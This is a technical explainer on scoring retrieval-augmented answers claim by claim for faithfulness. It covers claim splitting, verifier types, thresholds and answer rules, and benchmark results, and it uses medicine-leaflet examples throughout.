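# Scoring retrieval-augmented answers claim by claim, and setting faithfulness thresholds by level of risk

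## What a faithfulness score measures

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model. The system first searches a collection of documents, such as a hospital's guidelines or a firm's contracts, then gives the model the question along with the passages it found, called the retrieved context. Es, James and colleagues (2023) give two reasons in *Ragas* for building systems this way. A model's training text contains nothing about later events, and the model retains little of what appeared only rarely in that text.

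A model given retrieved passages can still add details from its training, or details with no source at all, and the answer doesn't show which details these are. A faithfulness score measures how much of an answer the retrieved context supports. To compute it, an evaluator splits the answer into claims (statements that someone could check one at a time), has a second model, the verifier, judge each claim against the retrieved context, and takes the share that pass. Developers can use the score to compare systems or, with a threshold, to decide whether a particular answer is fit to show to a user.

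### Four properties that come apart

Faithfulness, also called groundedness, is whether the retrieved context supports a claim. It differs from factuality, which is whether the claim is true. Suppose a pharmacy's help page answers questions from medicine leaflets, and the search returns an outdated leaflet that allows eight tablets a day when the current one allows six. The answer "up to eight tablets a day" is faithful but false. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, makes the same distinction, noting that an answer can be faithful to an incorrect retrieved context. If the search instead returns only the section on side effects, and the model adds from its training that the drug is an anti-inflammatory, the addition may be true but is unfaithful.

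Relevance is whether the answer addresses the question. If a user asks about drinking alcohol with the tablets and is told only that they are best taken with food, the answer is faithful but useless. Completeness is whether the answer includes everything in the context that the question called for. If the leaflet advises against the tablets for people with stomach ulcers and people in late pregnancy, but the answer to "who should avoid this?" mentions only ulcers, every claim is supported and the omission could still hurt someone.

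A faithfulness score cannot detect that omission, because it covers only the claims that the answer makes. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges the same limit in its own measure, which captures precision but not recall, so a model that writes fewer facts may score higher. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of long answers written from a supplied document, guards against this (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). In one example, the request is for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response says only that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document fully supports that sentence, but the benchmark fails the response because it does not answer the request.

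Es and colleagues treat completeness as part of relevance rather than scoring it separately, and they add a score for whether the retrieved passages are to the point. *ragR* (2026), a software package that still uses metrics from *Ragas*, reports two scores for the passages and two for the answer, which helps a developer tell a retrieval failure from a generation failure. In the example of the superseded leaflet, the model did what it should have done, and the fault lies in the document collection.

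### The formula and a worked example

The basic formula is a proportion:

F = (number of supported claims) / (number of all claims in the answer)

Suppose the retrieved passage of a painkiller leaflet reads: "Adults: one or two tablets at a time, with food. No more than six tablets in 24 hours." A user asks how to take the medicine, and the model answers that adults can take one or two tablets with food, leaving at least four hours between doses, up to six tablets in 24 hours. The answer contains four claims:

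1. Adults take one or two tablets at a time.
2. The tablets go with food.
3. Doses should be at least four hours apart.
4. The limit is six tablets in 24 hours.

The passage supports claims 1, 2 and 4. It contains no dosing interval, so claim 3 is unsupported, and F = 3/4 = 0.75.

The score does not identify the unsupported claim. It would be the same if the model had invented the advice about food instead of the interval, although the food advice matters much less to the patient. The score also depends on how the evaluator splits the answer into claims. An evaluator who treats claims 1 and 2 as a single claim gets 2/3 from the same text. With four claims, the score can take only five values, so a small difference between two short answers means little.

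### Supported, contradicted, not mentioned

A claim is "supported" if a reader could infer it from the retrieved context, "contradicted" if the context conflicts with it, and "not mentioned" if the context does neither. The four-hour interval is "not mentioned", but it would be "contradicted" if the passage specified six hours between doses. Research papers often call contradicted claims intrinsic hallucinations and unmentioned claims extrinsic hallucinations.

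In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had human annotators apply these labels to the sentences of RAG answers, and they count both "contradicted" and "not mentioned" as unfaithful. This follows from the definition, since nobody can infer a claim from a passage that doesn't mention it. There is also a practical reason, which is that Es and colleagues want the retrieved context to justify the answer, and a patient who checks the leaflet for the four-hour interval will find nothing there. The interval may be right, but a reader would not think to question it, because four hours is a plausible gap between doses of a painkiller.

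The strict reading also penalises correct background knowledge and harmless connecting remarks. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem with a fourth label, "supplementary", which counts as faithful, and Cheng and colleagues accept claims that do not require grounding.

Contradicted and unmentioned claims lower F equally, but it is useful to record them separately. A contradiction suggests that the model misread a passage it had. An unmentioned claim may mean that the search missed a passage and the model generated the claim without it. Confirming that a claim is unmentioned also takes more work. Min and colleagues sorted 30 unsupported facts from the search-based service PerplexityAI and found that a single Wikipedia sentence was enough to refute 13 of them. Identifying another seven required reading the whole page, often because a fact that belonged there was missing.

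### The claim threshold and the answer rule

Many verifiers return a number, usually from 0 to 1, instead of a yes or no. The claim threshold is the lowest verifier score at which the system accepts a claim. The answer rule is the condition that the verdicts on an answer's claims must meet before the system shows the answer, such as "every claim accepted". The table applies three claim thresholds to the leaflet answer, using made-up verifier scores.

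| Claim | In the leaflet? | Verifier score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two tablets at a time | Yes | 0.98 | accept | accept | accept |
| With food | Yes | 0.96 | accept | accept | accept |
| At least four hours between doses | No | 0.55 | accept (miss) | reject | reject |
| At most six tablets in 24 hours | Yes | 0.88 | accept | accept | reject (false alarm) |
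| Computed F | | | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A miss is an unsupported claim that the system accepts, and a false alarm is a supported claim that it rejects. F ranges from 0.50 to 1.00 across the three columns even though the answer and the leaflet are the same, so a faithfulness score means little without the claim threshold used to compute it.

The answer rule is a separate choice from the claim threshold. At a claim threshold of 0.7, the system sorts all four claims correctly. It then withholds the answer if the rule requires every claim to be accepted. If the rule requires at least 75 percent of claims to be accepted, the system shows the whole answer, including the invented interval that the verifier rejected.

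"A threshold of 0.9" is ambiguous. It can mean that each accepted claim needs a verifier score of at least 0.9, or that the system must accept at least 90 percent of an answer's claims. The first meaning doesn't specify how many claims may fail, and the second doesn't specify the score each claim needs. Under the 90 percent rule, an answer with fewer than ten claims must pass on all of them, since one rejection among nine leaves 0.89. An answer with twenty claims can have two rejected and still pass. Raising the claim threshold causes more false alarms, and if every claim must pass, a single false alarm is enough to withhold a good answer.

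Published systems combine these settings differently. The verifier in *Ragas* outputs only Yes or No, so its claim threshold is implicit in the model's judgement. FACTS Grounding fails a response if even one claim that carries information is ungrounded. Vectara, which sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software, applies a cut-off of 0.5 to a single score for the whole summary and has no separate claim threshold. Some other methods weight claims by importance when combining verdicts.

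### Where the method came from

The claim-by-claim approach took its present form in 2023, when Min and colleagues broke long texts into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and computed the share that a chosen knowledge source supports. They tried it on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. They wanted to grade texts that mix true and false statements. In ChatGPT's output at the time, an average sentence held 4.4 pieces of information, and 40 percent of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Some earlier evaluators had used a "partial support" label, but annotators tended to disagree on it. Others had required support for everything, which gives a mostly accurate text the same zero as a mostly false one.

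Their definition assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate, that every fact matters equally, and that the source never contradicts or repeats itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. These assumptions hold reasonably well for biographies checked against Wikipedia. They look weaker for the pharmacy, where a wrong interval is worse than wrong advice about food, and where one search can return both the old leaflet and the new one.

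Es and colleagues applied the idea to RAG later the same year, using the retrieved context as the source. They prompted a language model to turn each sentence of the answer into one or more statements, then to give a brief explanation and a Yes or No for each statement. To test the method, they used questions on 50 Wikipedia pages and compared an answer ChatGPT wrote from the page with one it wrote without it. The method picked the same answer as human annotators 95 percent of the time, against 72 percent when ChatGPT simply rated faithfulness from 0 to 10. This is good evidence for splitting answers into statements, but the test was easy. Telling those two answers apart is much easier than deciding whether a score of 0.75 is good enough to show an answer to a patient. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) extends claim-level evaluation to images, audio and video.

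### How often current models go beyond their documents

Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models still "frequently introduce unsupported information or contradictions" when they have relevant context. The measured rate depends heavily on who does the counting and what they count.

Vectara relaunched its hallucination leaderboard in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles from fields that include law, medicine and finance. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each model summarises each article using only the article's text, and Vectara's own commercial detector scores the summary. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, had the lowest rate of hallucinated summaries, at 3.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6 percent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10 percent.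 Rates rose with the length and complexity of the article. Refusals do not count against a model, so a model can lower its rate by declining hard articles. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate.

FACTS Grounding gives much higher failure rates. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2 percent of responses passing, so even the leader failed about one time in four. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed at 69.9 percent, GPT-5 at 69.6, Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0, Claude 4.5 Opus at 62.1 and GPT-5.1 at 50.0. Some responses kept to the document but failed because they did not answer the request.

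Both leaderboards count answers, whereas F counts claims, and the two methods can give very different failure rates. Suppose a model writes twenty claims per answer and 1.5 percent of its claims, spread at random, lack support. Its average F would be 0.985, but about 26 percent of its answers would contain at least one unsupported claim.

The judge models also make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared their two judges with human ratings of 320 responses, about 79 percent of which were grounded. Their precision and recall figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the 68 ungrounded responses and failed 42 of the 252 grounded ones, while GPT-5 passed 22 ungrounded responses and failed 69 grounded ones. If those error rates carried over to the leaderboard, a model whose answers were always grounded would score only about 78, close to the top model's 74.2. The published scores therefore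 probably overstate how often the best models' answers go beyond the document.

These figures describe models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may not score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored about five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS Grounding, a gap larger than the margins of error, but more than thirteen points higher on the benchmark's test of knowledge recalled without documents.

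## Splitting an answer into claims

The verifier checks only the claims it receives, so mistakes in splitting an answer affect the score. If the splitter (usually a prompted language model) leaves a statement out, that statement cannot lower F. If it changes a statement, the verdict applies to a claim the answer doesn't contain. Published splitters differ mainly in how finely they divide a sentence and how much of the surrounding text they copy into each claim.

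### From sentences to claims

Suppose a user of the pharmacy's help page asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets. The model replies: "Good question. Ibuprofen can make some blood pressure medicines less effective. Adults should not take it for more than ten days unless a doctor advises it, and should take it with food."

The splitter first selects the text that makes checkable claims and drops phrases such as "Good question". When a sentence mixes opinion with fact, it keeps only the fact. For example, the prompt published in *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) reduces "The innovative Company X released Product Y" to "Company X released Product Y". It also excludes recommendations and statements about what the model could not find. Those exclusions suit encyclopaedic text, but on the help page they could remove the ten-day limit, which is worded as advice. They could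 also remove a sentence such as "the leaflet does not mention alcohol", which can be checked against the retrieved context. Anyone who borrows a published prompt should compare its exclusions with the kind of answers their system writes.

The next step is decontextualization, which means rewriting each statement so that a reader can understand it alone. For example, "it" becomes "ibuprofen", "the study" becomes the study's name, and "next year" becomes a date. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) gives its splitter the user's question and two sentences on either side. If a reference is still unclear, the splitter returns a fixed message instead of a claim. Claimify, the splitter introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), also detects sentences that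 still have several plausible readings in context. Guessing which reading is meant could produce a claim that the answer does not make.

The splitter then divides any sentence that makes more than one claim. It can usually turn items joined by "and" into separate claims. But from "A water molecule is composed of two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom", it should not extract "A water molecule is composed of two hydrogen atoms", because "composed of" implies a complete list.

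Dividing a sentence can also strip its qualifiers, such as a negation, a quantity, a date or a condition. If "some" disappears from the ibuprofen answer, a warning about certain medicines becomes a warning about all of them. If "unless a doctor advises it" disappears, a limit with an exception becomes absolute. Magomere and colleagues guard against this by having the splitter list the relationships in a sentence (cause, time, comparison, attribution, negation) before it writes any claims. Liu and colleagues keep negation inside the verb phrase, so that "has not been reported" stays in one piece. A careful split of the ibuprofen answer gives three claims:

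1. Ibuprofen can make some blood pressure medicines less effective.
2. Adults should not take ibuprofen for more than ten days unless a doctor advises it.
3. Adults should take ibuprofen with food.

The splitter, or a separate program, then removes claims that repeat earlier ones, since F would count them twice. A final check confirms that each claim follows from the answer and that each checkable statement in the answer appears in some claim.

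### Keeping the retrieved context out of the splitter's prompt

The splitter needs only the question and the answer, not the retrieved context, to restate what the answer asserts. Suppose the answer allows eight tablets a day and the retrieved leaflet allows six. A splitter that sees the leaflet may write "six" in the claim. The verifier then accepts the claim, although the user still reads "eight". Huang (2025) warns in *DecMetrics* that a splitter can produce true claims by altering a false statement, so that the score overstates the answer's accuracy. The leaflet could also lead the splitter to add details that the answer omitted, or to skip statements that the leaflet does not cover, which are the ones a faithfulness score is meant to catch.

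The splitters of Magomere and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues both use only the question and neighbouring text, so some references stay unresolved. If an answer refers to "the other medicine" and only the leaflet names it, the splitter cannot supply the name. The user cannot either, so "ambiguous" is a fair result.

### One sentence split three ways

Liu and colleagues compare ways of writing claims, using a short text about France. After placing the country in Europe, the text reads, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." RefChecker, a 2024 system, writes each claim as a triple of subject, relation and object. VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced in 2024, writes whole sentences that keep their modifiers. TriQua writes a triple and attaches qualifiers to it. The table covers the population sentence in a case where the retrieved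 passage gives the same figure for 2025 instead of 2026.

| Design | Claims from the population sentence | Units counted | Score with the wrong year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | France has a population of 64.5 million; that figure dates from 2026; that figure excludes overseas departments | 3 | 2/3 |
| VeriScore | One sentence with the figure, the year and the exclusion | 1 | 0 |
| TriQua | France has a population of 64.5 million, with one qualifier for the year and one for the exclusion | 3 | 2/3 |

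With the supported claim about Europe included, the answer scores 3/4 under RefChecker and TriQua and 1/2 under VeriScore. A rule that requires a score of at least 75 percent would therefore show the answer under RefChecker and TriQua but withhold it under VeriScore. A rule that requires every claim to pass would withhold it under all three, so the choice of design matters less when the rule is strict.

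RefChecker and TriQua give the same score here, but their scores can differ on a correct answer. Suppose the passage confirms the figure for 2026 and also gives a larger total that includes the overseas departments. RefChecker's first triple leaves out the exclusion of those departments, so a verifier may reject it as inconsistent with the total. TriQua's verifier checks the triple together with its qualifiers, labels the whole, and lists any parts that failed. The score then counts the parts separately.

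This partial credit can understate an error. If an answer tells children over 12 to take one tablet and the leaflet says over 16, TriQua would credit the dose and reject the age, for a score of 1/2, but a parent of a 13-year-old would still have read a wrong instruction. VeriScore's zero describes that sentence better, although it doesn't show which part is wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested the three designs on 157 biographies that ChatGPT wrote, comparing each computed score with one based on human labels. With the largest Qwen 3.5 model, the average gap was 8.2 percentage points for TriQua, 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore. The human score was a share of small atomic facts, which favours designs that count small units. Even so, the best and worst designs differed by less than one point, so the choice of design hardly matters for simple biographies.

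### How much context a claim should carry

An error is easy to locate when a claim contains a single fact, but a claim is easier to interpret when it includes its context. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) shows how these aims conflict, using a false sentence from a biography of the film director Quentin Tarantino: "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema."

Splitting in the style of *FActScore* yields the claims that he was a director, that he worked in 1930s cinema, and that he was highly influential in directing. Two of the three are true, so F is 2/3, but none of them names him. Decontextualizing each claim adds the name and, in this example, also copies "1930s" into all three. All three are then false and F is 0, because a single error counts three times. Decontextualizing each sentence before splitting it can instead raise the score, because every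 sentence can produce the true claim that Tarantino is an American filmmaker, and each repetition counts.

DnDScore keeps both versions of a claim. The verifier receives the decontextualized version as background and judges only the small one. Wanner and colleagues ran this method and the simpler ones on biographies from 12 language models, always with the same 7-billion-parameter verifier:

| What the verifier judges | Background supplied | Average share supported |
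|---|---|---|
| Small claims | None | 33.0% |
| Claims decontextualized after splitting | None | 46.0% |
| Small claims | Original sentence | 41.5% |
| Small claims | Decontextualized claim, written in the same step | 51.6% |
| Claims split from a decontextualized sentence | Decontextualized sentence | 61.5% |

The biographies were the same, yet the score nearly doubled between the lowest row and the highest. The test compares the methods only with one another, not with human verdicts, so it doesn't establish which score is right. The verifier was also small and is now old, and a stronger one may be less sensitive to missing context. The result is still a good reason not to compare faithfulness scores from different splitters.

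With claims from the joint method, decontextualizing changed about 16 percent of verdicts from false to true, and in nearly half of those cases it had replaced a pronoun. It changed about 3 percent from true to false. Some of those changes were useful corrections, but others came from errors in the added context. In one case, the small claim correctly said that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career, but the splitter added another wrestler's real name. The verifier rejected the expanded claim, but accepted the small claim when given both versions and asked to judge only that one.

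### Splitters trained for a particular verifier

The best size for a claim also depends on the verifier. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) defines atomicity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in a claim, so a claim with one fact scores 0 and a less atomic claim with four facts scores 2. The paper measures a verifier's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false". With retrieved passages, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was most confident about claims with one fact. A smaller T5 model, fine-tuned for fact-checking, was most confident about claims with four.

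Dynamic Decomposition trains a small network to decide whether to split each claim in two again. The network is rewarded when the verifier's confidence rises. Confidence rose by 0.07 on average, and accuracy rose by 0.12 on claims from PerplexityAI. On claims from ChatGPT, the higher confidence came with little or no gain in accuracy, and sometimes a loss. For four-fact ChatGPT claims checked against retrieved passages, Dynamic Decomposition produced higher confidence than the *FActScore* prompt (0.644 vs. 0.616) but lower accuracy (0.652 vs. 0.844). A splitter trained this way can learn to write claims that the verifier judges with high confidence but incorrectly.

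Magomere and colleagues therefore reward both agreement with human labels and performance on a checklist for claim quality. They first train an 8-billion-parameter model on splits written by a much larger one, then apply these rewards. The table gives their averages over six test settings. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and balances precision and recall across supported and unsupported inputs. It is unrelated to the faithfulness score F.

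| Splitter | Claims per input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| *FActScore* prompt | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| Dynamic Decomposition | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 71.8 |

The *FActScore* prompt produced about 11 claims per ChatGPT sentence, while the trained splitter produced 2.4. Three annotators who did not know which system had written each split found that the *FActScore* splits covered the text well but almost always contained overlapping claims. Some claims were trivial, such as the claim that 12 February 2025 is a date.

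Training improved on the VeriScore prompt by only two points. Its main benefit is lower cost, since the small trained model slightly outperformed a 405-billion-parameter model with the same prompt (71.1). Training also makes the splitter dependent on its verifier. When Magomere and colleagues used a different verifier, macro-F1 on single PerplexityAI sentences fell from 73.2 to 67.0. A developer who changes the verifier should therefore retest the splitter.

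### Measuring the quality of a split

Most evaluations ask whether the claims follow from the answer (entailment), whether they include everything checkable in it (coverage), and whether each can stand alone (decontextualization). Huang turns similar requirements into formulas. Correctness is the share of claims that the original text supports. Completeness is the probability, according to a language-inference model, that the claims joined together support the original. For redundancy, Huang groups claims that overlap in meaning and computes the entropy of the groups:

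H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of claims in group k. With base-2 logarithms, four distinct claims give H = 2. If two of the four have the same meaning, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and H falls to 1.5. A splitter that returns a sentence unchanged scores perfectly on correctness and completeness but has an entropy of zero. H also rises with the amount of content, so it is suitable for comparing splitters on the same text but not for comparing different answers.

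Metropolitansky and Larson report that 99 percent of Claimify's claims followed from the source text, which tied with one existing method and beat the others. They measure decontextualization by whether adding the context missing from a claim would change its verdict. This test is useful because it doesn't penalize harmless omissions, such as a pronoun that no reader could misunderstand.

Liu and colleagues had two large models judge the output of all three designs. On the ChatGPT biographies, at least 99 percent of claims followed from the text under every design. The table shows results for the harder test, 200 GPT-4 answers on subjects such as business, psychology and virology. Each range spans the two judges' results.

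| Splitter | Claims that follow from the answer | Claims that stand alone |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 90.6–92.9% | 91.3–92.4% |
| VeriScore | 95.7–97.0% | 96.8–98.0% |
| TriQua | 98.1–98.5% | 94.2–95.4% |

VeriScore's claims stand alone more often, but Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes adds context missing from the source. TriQua produced about 50 claims per answer, so even at its rate of altering claims, a typical answer contains up to one altered claim.

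The entailment figures also miss some lost details. The judges' instructions allow a claim to drop a date or a place, so "Alice played for Team B" counts as faithful to a sentence that says she did so in 2008. In a contract or a financial report, the date may matter most. The comparison doesn't measure coverage either. RefChecker produced only about half as many claims as the other two designs on these answers, which suggests it left material out.

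Human checks are rarer. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) read 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. All but one were faithful to the answer (99.8 percent) and 397 could stand alone (96.8 percent). The model had missed three claims. A current model can evidently split plain factual prose very well, but the sample is small, and prose of this kind contains fewer exceptions and conditions than a medicine leaflet or a lease.

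A sentence can have more than one faithful split. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators each divided the same 277 sentences into claims. They produced the same number of claims for 211 sentences, while ChatGPT produced more for 48 and fewer for 18. The denominator of F therefore differed for about a quarter of the sentences.

### Whether splitting improves the verdict

A verifier can also judge a passage as a whole, which often works better for short inputs. Liu and colleagues tested both approaches on ClearFacts, a set of 1,590 claims paired with evidence. With the largest Qwen 3.5 model, direct checking reached an overall F1 of 86.2, against 85.9 for TriQua, 83.6 for VeriScore and 81.1 for RefChecker. Direct checking also scored highest with each of the four other models they tried, beating TriQua by 1.9 to 4.1 points.

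The loss came mainly from false alarms. In the setting with the widest gap, direct checking rejected 19 percent of supported claims and TriQua rejected 27 percent, while both missed about 3.5 percent of unsupported ones. Splitting gives the verifier several chances to reject a claim, because rejecting any part rejects the whole. Liu and colleagues read 50 cases in which TriQua had rejected a claim that both direct checking and the official label accepted. In 20 of them TriQua was too strict or wrong, and in four the split had damaged the claim. But in 23 the original claim contained an overstatement or some other flaw, so part of the apparent loss comes from lenient labels.

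Earlier work reached similar conclusions. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims into two to four facts made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for specialised checkers, while multiplying the cost by two to four. It advised against splitting until doing so clearly improved accuracy. Liu and colleagues report that *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) found that splitting can hurt a strong verifier on short claims because extraction errors accumulate. Lu and colleagues report that the same paper found that weaker verifiers gained more than strong ones from the simpler claims.

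*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped only when each part came with evidence chosen for it. When every part came with the same evidence as the whole claim, splitting did not improve results on two of the datasets and could make them worse. This is a problem for RAG, where the simplest design gives the verifier the full retrieved context for every claim. ProgramFC, which *CREDENCE* (2026) cites as a case where splitting improved accuracy, retrieves separate evidence for each part.

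The main defence of splitting is that these tests used single short claims, mostly averaging between 20 and 36 tokens, and asked for one verdict on each. A RAG answer may run to several paragraphs, and from a single verdict of "unsupported" the developer cannot tell which sentence to remove, nor the user which one to distrust. ClearFacts also supplies the evidence, so it cannot measure the benefit of searching separately for each claim. The results favour checking a one-sentence answer whole, but a long answer has to be checked in units small enough to locate an error. Whether sentences are small enough remains an open question.

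Bouchard and colleagues provide some evidence that scoring claims works better than scoring whole sentences. In biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72 percent of claims were correct but only 46 percent of sentences were, so removing every faulty sentence would also remove many correct claims. Two grading models agreed on 89 to 92 percent of claims and on 82 to 85 percent of sentences. Methods for detecting errors were also better at telling correct claims from incorrect ones than at doing the same for sentences. Those methods compared repeated answers from the same model instead of using retrieved documents, so the advantage may be larger or smaller in RAG.

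Splitting long answers into claims can catch more unsupported answers, but it can also reject more supported ones. Magomere and colleagues compared two splitters on long responses from Microsoft Copilot, using web search results as evidence. Dynamic Decomposition left the responses almost whole, at 1.7 claims each. It accepted 94 percent of the supported responses but caught only 8 percent of the unsupported ones. Their own splitter produced about 31 claims per response, caught 50 percent of the unsupported responses and accepted 61 percent of the supported ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was 55.5 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for Dynamic Decomposition and 50 percent for guessing.

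## Checking a claim against the retrieved text

A verifier takes one claim and some or all of the retrieved context, often along with the user's question. It returns a verdict, a verifier score or both, and some verifiers also identify the passage that decided the verdict. Some tools of this kind measure something closer to factuality than faithfulness. The checkers that Sardana (2025) compares in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* read the question, the context and the response, then output a score from 0 to 1 for confidence that the response is correct.

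The main families of verifier are embedding similarity, entailment models, small models trained for grounded checking, and large models prompted as judges.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. To score a claim c, the verifier takes its highest cosine with any retrieved passage d:

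s(c) = max over d of cos(φ(c), φ(d))

Here φ is the embedding model. The method takes very little computation, and many search systems already have the passage vectors. But "no more than six tablets" and "no more than eight tablets" differ by one word, so their vectors are nearly the same. A high cosine shows that the claim is about the same thing as the passage, but so are most plausible errors.

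Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested a detector that averaged three scores for a whole answer: embedding similarity, an entailment score and a token-by-token comparison. Sinha set the detector's threshold separately on each dataset so that it would flag about 95 percent of hallucinated answers, then counted how many faithful answers it also flagged.

| Dataset | Where the errors came from | Hallucinated answers flagged | Faithful answers flagged |
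|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Synthetic: answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Answers by six models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | Answers by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

A swapped answer belongs to another question, so it has little similarity to the document. On a scale where higher means more suspicious, swapped answers averaged 0.49 and faithful ones 0.11, with no overlap. On HaluEval, answers with errors averaged 0.33 and faithful ones 0.30. Catching 95 percent of those errors meant lowering the threshold from 0.474 to 0.060, which also flagged nearly every faithful answer. Embedding similarity alone flagged every faithful HaluEval answer, even with a large OpenAI embedding model. The WikiBio figure is less certain because only about 19 of its 238 texts were faithful.

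Sinha also had GPT-4o-mini judge HaluEval answers. It caught 67 percent of the hallucinated answers and flagged only 7 percent of the faithful ones. This was far better than the embedding method, which would flag about 78 percent of faithful answers with its threshold relaxed to catch the same share of hallucinations. Sinha takes the 7 percent figure as proof that reasoning solves the task, but the judge still missed a third of the errors. The first row of the table is the most useful warning for developers, because a test built from swapped answers would have shown a perfect detector.

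### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. These three probabilities add up to 1. When the retrieved text is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis, the three outcomes correspond to the labels "supported", "contradicted" and "not mentioned", and the probability of entailment can serve as the verifier score.

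The developer has to decide how much text to use as the premise. Sinha's entailment score compares each sentence of the answer with each retrieved document, keeps the best document for each sentence, and then keeps the worst sentence:

S = min over sentences r of ( max over documents d of P(d entails r) )

Suppose one sentence scores 0.95 against the first document and 0.10 against the second, while another scores 0.20 and 0.30. Their best scores are 0.95 and 0.30, and S is the lower of the two, 0.30. Taking the maximum works when one document contains the whole fact. Using all the retrieved text as the premise removes that requirement, but a small contradiction is easier to miss in a longer text.

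The wording of the hypothesis matters too. These models learned from pairs of plain statements, so "a person directed *Inception*" works as a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is "This text contains information about who directed *Inception*", they judge whether the topic matches instead.

On HaluEval, Sinha's single entailment model flagged every faithful answer, just as the embeddings did. A pair of entailment models caught 93 percent of the errors while flagging 57 percent of the faithful answers. That is still far too many false alarms for use, but the improvement is evidence against Sinha's view that all such methods fail alike.

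Training on examples from the target domain can help considerably. *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry in a contest on claims drawn from an AI research assistant. The entry used a majority vote of three fine-tuned entailment-style models and reached a weighted F1 of 0.60 across the three labels. DeepSeek-R1 with a prompt reached 0.49, and GPT-4o with a majority vote over ten runs reached 0.43. The test set put prompted models at a disadvantage because it contained only claims on which a human expert and a language-model checker had disagreed. Its labels were also inconsistent, and the fine-tuned models could learn the annotators' habits while the prompted ones followed the written definitions. The result is therefore a good reason to train on one's own labelled claims, but only weak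 evidence for preferring small models in general.

### Small models trained for grounded checking

Ordinary entailment data contains few claims like those in model-written answers. *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to generate examples with realistic and difficult errors, then used them to train a 770-million-parameter model to check every fact in a claim and combine information from several sentences. The model matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost.

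The same project released LLM-AggreFact, which is now the standard benchmark. It combines eleven datasets of claims, each paired with a source document and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. It scores verifiers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here because the labels can be very uneven. In the test portion of RAGTruth, the largest of the eleven datasets, people labelled 15,102 claims as supported and 1,269 as unsupported. A verifier that accepted every claim would be 92 percent accurate, but its balanced accuracy would be 50 percent, the same as guessing. The headline score is the unweighted mean of the eleven results, so a dataset with 358 claims counts as much as RAGTruth with 16,371.

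A later MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters, trained partly on examples written by Llama 3.1 405B, outperformed much bigger models. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* attributes this to the selection of training data.

Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write a short rationale before its verdict. They trained it on rationales written by GPT-4o-mini, keeping the 24,100 cases in which GPT-4o-mini's verdict matched the human label. Their model scored 78.1 on LLM-AggreFact, against 77.4 for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. The same model trained on verdicts alone scored 57.5, so they conclude that the reasoning is essential.

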